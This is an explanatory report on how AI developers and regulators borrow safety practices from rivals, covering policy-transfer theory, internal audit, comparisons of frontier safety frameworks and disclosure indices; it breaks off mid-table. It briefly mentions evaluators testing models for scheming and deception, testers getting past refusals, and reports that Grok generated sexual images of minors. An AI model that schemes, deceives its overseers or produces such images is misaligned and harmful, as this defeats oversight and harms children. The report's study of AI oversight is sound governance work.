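# How AI developers and regulators learn from rivals' safety practices

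## What counts as learning from a rival's safety practice?

Companies that build advanced AI read one another's safety policies, test reports and accident disclosures, and some then change their own practice. Governments do much the same with one another's AI laws and testing bodies. Political scientists call this policy transfer, which means using knowledge about one organisation's or jurisdiction's policies or institutions in another. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines the term broadly, to include borrowing administrative arrangements and ideas as well as policies, from the past as well as from elsewhere.

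Lesson-drawing is the voluntary form of policy transfer, in which people study how a programme works elsewhere and judge whether it would work at home. Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy across many adopters, which researchers study as a pattern rather than case by case. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) lists learning, competition and emulation as the usual mechanisms of diffusion. A rule shared by two companies is therefore weak evidence of learning, because a law may have required it of both, or each may have wanted to look respectable.

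### The parties and their documents

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, staff and investment. Regulators have rivals too, in the looser sense that the European Union and California both write rules for the same companies.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) names three. METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular assesses how well models can mount cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a more demanding role, in which auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims.

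AI safety institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office, have that power. The AI Office receives safety documents from the developers that have signed the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act.

Most of what these parties know about a developer comes from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write one, four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by December 2025.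 Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which work as if-then rules. In the version Anthropic used in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most such risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

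A system card is narrower than a framework. In it, a developer reports the tests it ran on one model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. This provides some of the evidence about whether the company kept the promises in its framework.

### The layers of a practice

Suppose a developer reads in a rival's safety framework that internal audit must check whether the company complies with the framework, and considers adopting the same rule. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team that continuously assesses an organisation's risk management, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. The published version, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024), adds that the team typically reports to the board's audit committee.

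The developer in the example would have something to learn, because many frameworks lack the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, and seven companies got 0% for internal audit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds some provision for accountability in all twelve. Both results can be true because a company can state a general intention to have oversight without assigning any work to an audit team.

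The developer has read one sentence about a practice that has several parts, some of which are written down more fully than others.

| Layer | In the audit example | What a document gives the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The sentence that makes internal audit check compliance | All of it |
| Procedure | How auditors choose what to examine, which records they request, how they follow up a breach | As much as the rival publishes |
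| Staff and authority | Auditors who can read a model evaluation, an audit chief with the board's ear, the right to demand records | A job title and a reporting line |
| Results | Breaches found, repairs made, releases held back | The rival's own account of them |

Written rules are the easiest part of a rival's safety practice to copy. A developer or regulator can also copy a procedure if the rival has published it in enough detail. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether staff respond to auditors. A borrower can read about a rival's results but has to produce its own.

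Gomez and colleagues reach a similar ordering from the auditor's perspective by asking what information supports each kind of conclusion. Policies and organisation charts, which are mostly public or nearly so, show what a company intends. Internal procedures and system documentation let a reviewer judge whether a control is well designed. The reviewer needs interviews, walkthroughs and incident records to find out whether staff follow it. Judging technical controls requires logs, evaluation results and sometimes access to the model.

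An outside reviewer can learn a good deal about a safety practice without access to the model's weights. When OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from documentation, without the weights, and could still recommend changes. This let it assess the design of the test, which is less than confirming the outcome.

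The gap between the upper and lower layers can be very wide. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which suffered a major data breach in 2017. Investigators found that Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had still left known vulnerabilities unpatched. A competitor that had studied the company's paperwork in 2016 would have found respectable policies without learning that they were failing.

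### Rose's four steps

Rose (1991), in *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, asked under what circumstances, and to what extent, a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. His account amounts to a procedure in which a borrower searches for programmes, models how one works, compares conditions in the two places, and estimates how the programme would perform at home. The borrower can decide at any point not to adopt it.

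Rose observes that officials do not normally search for lessons and start only when they are dissatisfied with what they have. In the audit example, the company might start searching after discovering that staff released a model before finishing an evaluation that the framework required, and that nobody outside the safety team noticed. It could draw on its own past experience of financial or security audits, or look at other organisations. Rose says that where people look depends on their subjective sense of who is close to them, on networks of experts, on how far governments depend on one another, and on the authority of international bodies. None of these guarantees that they find the best example. An AI developer will probably turn first to the two or three companies it regards as peers, which is arguably the wrong place to look for lessons on internal audit. The practice dates back to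 the 1930s and is standard in banks and listed companies, so the developer may learn more from a bank than from another AI company.

After finding a candidate, the borrower builds a model of it, an account of cause and effect that would make sense outside the place where the programme runs. In internal audit, roughly, the chief audit executive, who heads the function, proposes a plan and the board approves it. The auditors gather evidence of what staff did, compare it with what the framework requires, and report departures to the board. The board orders repairs, and the auditors return later to check whether anyone made them. The process depends on every step. If the chief audit executive answers to the head of research, the auditors report to the person they are criticising. If the auditors cannot open evaluation records, they can confirm that a test took place but not whether it was any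 good. The sentence in the rival's framework contains almost none of this, so building the model also shows the borrower what it does not know.

The borrower next compares its own conditions with the rival's. Suppose the rival belongs to a large listed company with a long-established audit department, while the borrower is a private firm whose founders dominate the board. The borrower would have to create an audit department, whereas the rival only had to add an item to an existing department's list. Gomez and colleagues report the difficulties that Schuett foresaw: audits interfere with release schedules, they require highly specialised technical expertise, and independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving, founder-run company.

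If a programme is a bad match, the borrower can still adopt a different version of it. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit: employ the auditors, hire an outside firm for everything, or keep an audit chief inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The British bank Monzo used all three between 2018 and 2024, moving from a fully outsourced function to a shared one and then to a largely in-house team. In a later paper, Rose warned that developing countries tend to copy developed countries' current policies when they should look at what those countries did to develop. An AI start-up that modelled itself on Monzo's 2024 audit team would be making that mistake, because the bank's 2018 arrangement is the better match.

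The last step is the forecast, which Rose calls prospective evaluation. Part of the forecast for the audit rule can be calculated. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so three releases could go out between audits. An unscheduled rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases.

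How useful a yearly audit is depends on what the auditors examine. Decision rights and sign-off rules change slowly, so a yearly check that the right committee approved each release would stay useful. A finding that a model's filters withstand attack goes out of date as soon as attackers devise a new method. An organization that borrows a rival's audit rule might therefore predict that the rule, as written, would catch skipped approvals but reveal little about whether the safeguards still work. This prediction is better than "audit will make us safer" because a year of audits could prove it wrong.

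### Degrees of transfer and causes of failure

Rose describes what a careful borrower would do. To study borrowing that has already happened, Dolowitz and Marsh ask who transferred what, from where, why, and to what degree.

What a company learns from a rival's framework depends partly on who leads the work, and two people can take different lessons from the same sentence. If the company's lawyers lead, they may want a provision that satisfies the EU's Code of Practice. A head of safety who is worried about skipped evaluations will want auditors with the right to see test records.

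Dolowitz and Marsh place the reasons for copying a practice on a range from free choice to coercion, and the audit rule falls somewhere in the middle. The Code of Practice obliges its signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but it lets them decide the structure and staffing. A signatory that copies its rival's audit rule is therefore choosing how to meet a requirement set by the regulator.

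Transfer has four degrees: copying, emulation, combination and inspiration. Copying is direct and complete, and competitors can rarely do it because they see a rival's rule but very little of what supports it. In emulation, the borrower takes the idea and works out the details for itself. It might keep the principle that someone independent of management checks compliance and reports to the board, but pay an outside firm to do it. (Diffusion researchers use "emulation" differently, to mean adopting a policy because it seems the proper thing to have.) Combination mixes several sources. A developer might combine the rival's rule with a cooling-off period from banking, so that nobody audits controls they recently helped to design. In inspiration, the loosest degree, a developer might start thinking about missed evaluations because of the rival's rule, and end up with a confidential channel for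 staff to report them but no audit team.

Dolowitz and Marsh also name three ways transfer leads to failure. In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the programme works at its source. The developer may believe that its rival's auditors inspect evaluation records, when in fact they check that the right people signed a form. In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out something that made the original work. For example, a company might adopt the audit rule but give the job to a team under the chief executive. Development scholars have a harsher term, isomorphic mimicry, for copying an institution's outward form without the capability that made it succeed. In inappropriate transfer, the borrower ignores differences between its own circumstances and the source's. A yearly audit that suits a company with one major release a year may be of little use to a company with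 four, even if the borrower understands and copies every detail correctly.

*The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research* objects that Dolowitz and Marsh's categories redescribe failure as different forms of transfer, when an explanation would need reasons that are independent of the outcome. The objection is serious because if the borrowed audit function fails, someone can always find a missing element afterwards and call the transfer incomplete, whereas if it succeeds without that element, nobody will mention it. Rose's second step is part of the remedy, since a borrower that has written down beforehand which links it considers essential can later check whether the failure came from one of them. Without such a record, the three types are more useful for checking a practice before adoption than for explaining its failure afterwards.

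The literature also tends to favour borrowing. Benson and Jordan's (2011) review of research on policy transfer describes a strand of work that promotes transfer as a way to stimulate innovation and to deal with failures that home-grown policies have not fixed. But a developer has also drawn a lesson if it works through Rose's steps and concludes that its rival's audit rule would not suit it.

### When the borrower competes with its source

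All of this theory came from studying governments, and a ministry that copies another country's job-training scheme takes nothing away from that country. An AI developer borrows from a company competing for the same customers, which changes several of the steps.

A rival has its own reasons for what it discloses about its safety practices. Schuett lists the signal it sends as one of the benefits of internal audit to a developer, and a company can want that signal more than the audit. A company can also have good reasons to withhold information. Gomez and colleagues warn that detailed descriptions of safety controls may help attackers get around them, so even a rival that is willing to share will hold back some of what others need to understand its practices accurately.

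It is also harder to judge whether the rule works for the rival that already uses it. A job-training scheme produces employment figures every year. But when an audit function is meant to help prevent a catastrophe and none occurs, an outsider can't tell whether the audits helped or the company was lucky. The borrower has to rely on intermediate results, such as how many breaches the auditors found and how quickly managers fixed them, and a rival has little commercial reason to publish its own breaches.

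A developer that borrows the rule must pay for the auditors and accept any delay they cause, while much of the benefit of a less likely catastrophe goes to the public and even to its competitors. It could therefore follow Rose's steps faithfully, conclude that the rule would work, and still decline to adopt it. A government that turned down an effective programme would at least have to answer to the voters who went without it.

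Competition can also encourage developers to adopt safety measures. Stelling and colleagues point out that one developer's commitment to a measure is evidence against the claim that the measure is impractical. Once a rival has an audit rule, a company without one can no longer say that nobody in the industry could manage it, and regulators, investors and its own staff can point this out.

A company can also move much faster than a legislature. Its board could adopt the rival's sentence in an afternoon and, if the policy were purely voluntary, drop it just as easily. But under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A developer that copies the audit rule and never hires the auditors is therefore taking a legal risk. Nobody can yet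 say how large that risk is because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

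## How are developers' safety practices compared?

A developer that wants to borrow a safety practice has to find out which rivals have it and how their versions differ. The twelve published safety frameworks run to more than a hundred pages, so few people will read them all. Several outside organisations now compare them. Some list what each framework contains and others give marks, and the two methods can leave quite different impressions of the same company. These comparisons are recent because the frameworks are also recent. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025.

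### METR's catalogue

The simplest comparison lists which companies' safety policies include which elements. METR did this for nine recurring elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and quoted the relevant passages company by company. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies. The December 2025 edition covers twelve and includes the matching provisions of the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

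All twelve frameworks include some provision for accountability, safeguards for deployed models, and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. The least common element, full capability elicitation, appears in seven. It means testing a model hard enough that the results don't understate what it can do.

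A company drafting a rule on when to stop training can use the catalogue to find its rivals' wording in one place and see which risks they leave out. For example, G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, lists only biological threats and cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

METR does not grade the frameworks and calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive." It warns readers not to treat a gap between a framework and a legal requirement as a breach, because METR may have overlooked a passage, the law may not apply to that company or may not yet be in force, or the company may keep separate compliance documents. Grading would require deciding what a good framework contains, and METR notes that there is no agreement on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

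As the case of internal audit showed, a tick doesn't show how strong a commitment is. METR credits nine companies with rules on the timing and frequency of evaluations. On evaluation frequency, Stelling and colleagues gave three of these companies (OpenAI, Meta and Amazon) 0% and a fourth, Google DeepMind, 10%. The assessments differ because METR counts a promise to test at a certain stage, such as before deployment, while Stelling and colleagues wanted a regular interval. They gave Naver, a South Korean company, 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

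### SaferAI's scores

Assessors can grade developers' safety frameworks against existing risk management standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks with these standards to recommend what future standards for frontier AI should contain. Stelling and colleagues, working at the French non-profit SaferAI, drew on similar sources to create a marking scheme, which adapts practices that industries such as nuclear power and aviation have developed over decades.

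The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out which risks its models pose.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model had exceeded that level.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

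The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. They published each score with the passages it was based on, their reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

Each criterion is scored at one of seven values: 0% (for a subject the framework never mentions), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". For containment, the measures that stop people stealing a model, precise definition counts for 60% of the score and evidence that the measures are sufficient counts for 40%. Amazon got 90% for definition because it describes its security over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. It got 50% for evidence, which brought its containment score to 74%, the highest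 of the twelve. xAI got 0% because it wrote only that it had implemented appropriate standards.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company made public. This time the researchers scored only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a system card may record something the company did once, and that large companies would otherwise gain from publishing more. As a result, a company with good safety practices but a thin framework scores poorly.

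Scores were low, with a median of 18% and no company above 50% in any dimension. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Several details affect how reliable the ranking is. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third, as the study discloses. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers chose how to weight the four dimensions, and some placings depend on those weights. For example, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance, and across the other three dimensions OpenAI averages 33% to Anthropic's 29%.

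The criteria also cover whether a framework describes a process, but not how good the process is. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to identify a dangerous model before release.

### The peer ceiling

The most useful number in the study for anyone thinking about borrowing is the peer ceiling, the score a developer would get if it adopted the best practice found at any rival on every criterion. To calculate it, one takes the highest score on each criterion and then averages those scores using the normal weights. Suppose there are three developers and three equally weighted criteria:

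| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Developer B | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Developer C | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Peer ceiling | 60 | 50 | 30 | 46.7 |

No developer scores above 30, but a company that took its first practice from developer A, its second from B and its third from C would score 46.7. Even the developer with the lowest overall score has a practice that others could adopt.

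The same thing happens in the real scores for oversight. OpenAI got 90% for a board committee on safety and 0% for oversight by a body outside the board. Anthropic got 25% for the committee and 75% for outside oversight, because it has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI averages 45% and Anthropic 50%, while the ceiling, which takes the higher score on each measure, is about 83%.

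Across all 65 criteria the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap varies a good deal by dimension:

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling | Ceiling minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
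| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the widest and narrowest gaps have different causes. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and audits, so the governance gap may exist because AI companies have not adopted those practices. In risk analysis, good methods may not exist yet. If so, a developer can learn much more from its rivals about governance than about risk analysis.

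On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may therefore have something to learn from smaller developers. But the researchers also suggest that these high scores could arise because a company with less capable models is under less pressure to carry out its promises, so it can more easily write ambitious ones.

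One weakness of the ceiling is that scoring errors tend to push it up. Scoring involves judgement, so some scores will be too high and others too low. These errors tend to cancel out in an average, but the ceiling uses only the highest score, which is more likely to be too high. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion. Reviewers get eight scores in ten right, put one in ten a step too low, at 10%, and put one in ten a step too high, at 50%. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the twelve scores is too high, so the expected ceiling is about 43%, while the expected average is only 26%. Adding companies makes this worse, because an extra company can raise the ceiling but never lower it.

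The published ceiling is less inflated where the top score is far above the next one. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee at management level, and the runner-up scored 25%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, and no other developer scored above 25%. A scoring error of one step could not explain these gaps. However, the best score for a central risk function is NVIDIA's 50%, which the researchers gave while noting that the exact roles remain unspecified. Scoring NVIDIA one step lower would halve that figure. The governance ceiling is probably somewhat too high, but most of the gap would remain under stricter scoring.

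A more serious problem is that the ceiling depends on practices from different companies working together. Some obviously would, since Naver's testing interval doesn't interfere with Amazon's encryption, but this is much less clear for governance. The composite company would have G42's management committee, OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Microsoft's executives who each own a risk, and a board committee like the ones at OpenAI and Naver. In the versions that SaferAI graded, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision together, OpenAI's leadership makes it subject to reversal by the board, and Naver leaves it to the board or its risk committee. A company can adopt only one of these arrangements, and the other bodies will then do less than they did in the companies they came from. Such combinations can work, as they do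 in banks, but someone has to design them.

The dimension in which companies have the most to borrow is therefore also the one in which borrowed practices are hardest to combine. The 54% is good evidence that stronger commitments exist somewhere in the industry, but much weaker evidence that one company could reach that score by copying others. Stelling and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a practice that works for one company would transfer to another.

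Developers can learn little or nothing from their rivals on some criteria, because even the highest score is very low. All twelve companies score 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and 0% on expressing the risk they will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. None scores above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. A developer that studied only its competitors would conclude that it was keeping up on these criteria, despite its low scores.

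### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in summer 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. The indicators include results on safety benchmarks, rewards for people who report flaws, the treatment of whistleblowers, military contracts and lobbying on AI laws.

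The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that documents rarely cover, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of new models before release. This edition added questions about whether external evaluators have financial or other ties to the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI, which had replied before, did not. Completing the survey is one of the indicators, so a company that ignores it loses a mark as well as a chance to supply evidence.

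Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards. The institute let each expert decide what mattered most within a domain. The domain grade is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall grade is the average of the six domain grades. Individual grades are confidential. A company that disputes its Index grade can consult only the evidence sheets and the experts' comments, whereas SaferAI gives its reasoning for each criterion. However, the Index's experts can consider things that a checklist didn't anticipate.

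Anthropic received a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the report lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. The experts also criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development, in some cases by making those promises depend on what competitors do. Four of the nine companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had published no framework.

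Some of the findings concern tests, which SaferAI's method leaves out. None of the nine companies put the flagship model under review through a human uplift trial, which measures how much more harm people could do with the model's help. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how external testing related to internal use, saying this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

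### The same company under two assessments

Only five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | SaferAI: framework | Index: safety frameworks domain | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The institute and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five companies. Both also found that companies seldom state their thresholds in numbers and that independent oversight is weak. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be, because SaferAI supplied both the indicators for the institute's frameworks domain and the evidence behind them. Only the grading was independent, so on frameworks the agreement shows that two groups drew similar conclusions from much the same material.

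The assessments disagree most clearly about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead, while in the Index DeepMind is well ahead. Most of the difference comes from what each assessment counts. SaferAI rewards explicit wording, and Meta describes concrete scenarios in which someone could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Meta scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, against DeepMind's 13%. DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The experts behind the Index could also consider testing, research and conduct, where Meta did worse. They marked Meta down on governance for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper. An older scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also looked beyond frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

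Scope can't explain why DeepMind also leads in the frameworks domain, where the indicators come from SaferAI. One possible reason is timing, because SaferAI scored DeepMind's September 2025 framework, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026. Another is weighting, because DeepMind would overtake Meta by about 22% to 21% if SaferAI counted risk treatment double. The two assessments are therefore much closer on the frameworks than the reversed order suggests, and they disagree substantially only about the companies as a whole.

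xAI's case is different. Its 16% from SaferAI is close to the median, although it failed the Index. SaferAI gave it credit for breaking down, in five steps, how AI could contribute to a chemical or biological weapon, which the researchers call the industry's leading practice in published risk modelling. But xAI scored only 5% for risk treatment. The experts behind the Index found nobody at xAI with clear authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. They also failed it on current harms, where they cited reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors. A developer might do well to copy xAI's risk modelling and look elsewhere for safeguards. It could not have worked that out from either total, and for borrowing purposes the scores on single criteria are worth much more than the ranking.

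### Do developers respond to their scores?

Assessors hope that companies will use these comparisons to improve. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Their four references support this only weakly. Three are about corporate reputation or the shaming of corporate offenders in general, and the fourth is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, presumably cited by mistake.

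There is little direct evidence on whether public ratings lead AI developers to improve their safety practices, and some of it suggests they don't. SaferAI published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, which drew press coverage such as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). xAI revised its framework in August and Google DeepMind in September, and both lost points. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function". If a poor public score put strong pressure on a company, its revised framework would probably score higher. But these are only two cases, both revisions may have been under way before July, and a company can change its wording without changing what it does.

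G42 is a better example of a company including an assessor's criteria in its framework. SaferAI helped draft the framework, which scored 90% on five criteria, including external audit and protection for staff who report problems. However, G42 invited the assessor to help, which is different from responding to a low score. G42 has also promised an annual external review that will benchmark its practices against industry standards.

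Eight companies appear both in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and in the summer 2026 edition. According to the table in the later report, one company's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added two indicators on harms and military use. Meta, the one company whose grade rose, moved from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. It may have done so in response to its earlier grade. But the institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and those deadlines explain the change at least as well.

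The case for an effect on disclosure is clearer. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but the institute obtained some details of Meta's and Google DeepMind's arrangements from survey answers and related documents. Answering a questionnaire is a much smaller step than changing a practice, but it gives rivals and regulators information they can read.

Scores could also encourage companies to strengthen their stated commitments without improving their practices. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. Microsoft earned 50% on internal audit for stating that its framework falls under its corporate governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. OpenAI was one of the seven companies with 0%. Internal audit makes up 2.5% of the total, so OpenAI would gain 1.25 points by copying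 Microsoft's statement, even if it hired no auditor. That would be roughly enough to draw level with Anthropic at the top of the table.

Recent rules may make the influence of comparisons easier to trace. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which is hard for a company to judge without looking at its rivals. They must also keep a changelog that explains how and why they made each revision. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer tightens its audit rule after a bad score, researchers will be able to see whether it cites the score, a legal requirement or a competitor's example, although the reason it gives publicly may not be the real one.

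## How much can an outsider see?

METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute compare developers mostly on what those developers publish, and rival companies have little other information. A rival can read a developer's commitment but can't watch the developer carry it out. The developer decides which test details and security measures to describe, and it can later rewrite a commitment or not disclose safeguard failures. Researchers have measured how much developers leave out and how often they change commitments without announcing it.

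### Promises and conduct

Companies' promises to protect their model weights show how hard it is to judge conduct from outside. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that covered weight security. By the end of 2024, eleven of them had published nothing about how they were keeping this promise, according to earlier research cited in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

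Those eleven companies may have been protecting their weights without saying so. When Wan and colleagues later scored a partly different group of thirteen developers on the same point, some responded by describing their measures publicly for the first time, and eight of the thirteen disclosed enough to get the mark. Silence about a practice is therefore weak evidence that the practice is missing. A rival that concluded from the earlier silence that few companies secured their weights could have set its own standard too low.

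A rival can also buy access to the product and test how it behaves. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Developers rarely shared their training code. A customer who sends such a model a dangerous request can see whether it refuses, but not whether the refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter, how long the developer's own testers took to get past it, or how staff used the model before it went on sale.

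### What developers leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their general-purpose models. A Stanford-led group of mostly university researchers has published it since 2023. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

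The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves. The team compiled reports on six more from public sources and used an AI agent to search for anything the humans had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

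The Index's final average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. None of the three top scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) is among the twelve developers with a published safety framework, so a frontier developer would not usually study the safety practices of the most transparent companies.

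For that purpose a few indicators matter more than the total:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added after initial training | 8 |
| Its measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Its thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
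| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |

Most companies listed the risks and safeguards for their flagship models of May 2025, but few published results, and almost none published enough for anyone to repeat the work. A developer could copy a rival's list of safeguards from public documents without knowing which ones had any effect.

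The Index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers made some of the others stricter because companies had been earning points for uninformative answers, such as saying that a language model was capable of "text generation". The group of companies also changed. The four that the Index scored for the first time averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49.

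The better evidence of a decline comes from particular companies. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so this drop in participation probably lowered some scores too. Disclosure seems to have declined, but probably by less than the 17 points between the two averages.

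### How often do developers change a promise without saying so?

A rival that has studied a developer's framework carefully may still rely on a promise the developer has since changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers would learn about such changes from developers' own announcements.

Zhu collected all 43 public versions of the twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". A change to a commitment is material only if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the company binds itself, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

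For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

| Change | What the developer told readers | Classification |
|---|---|---|
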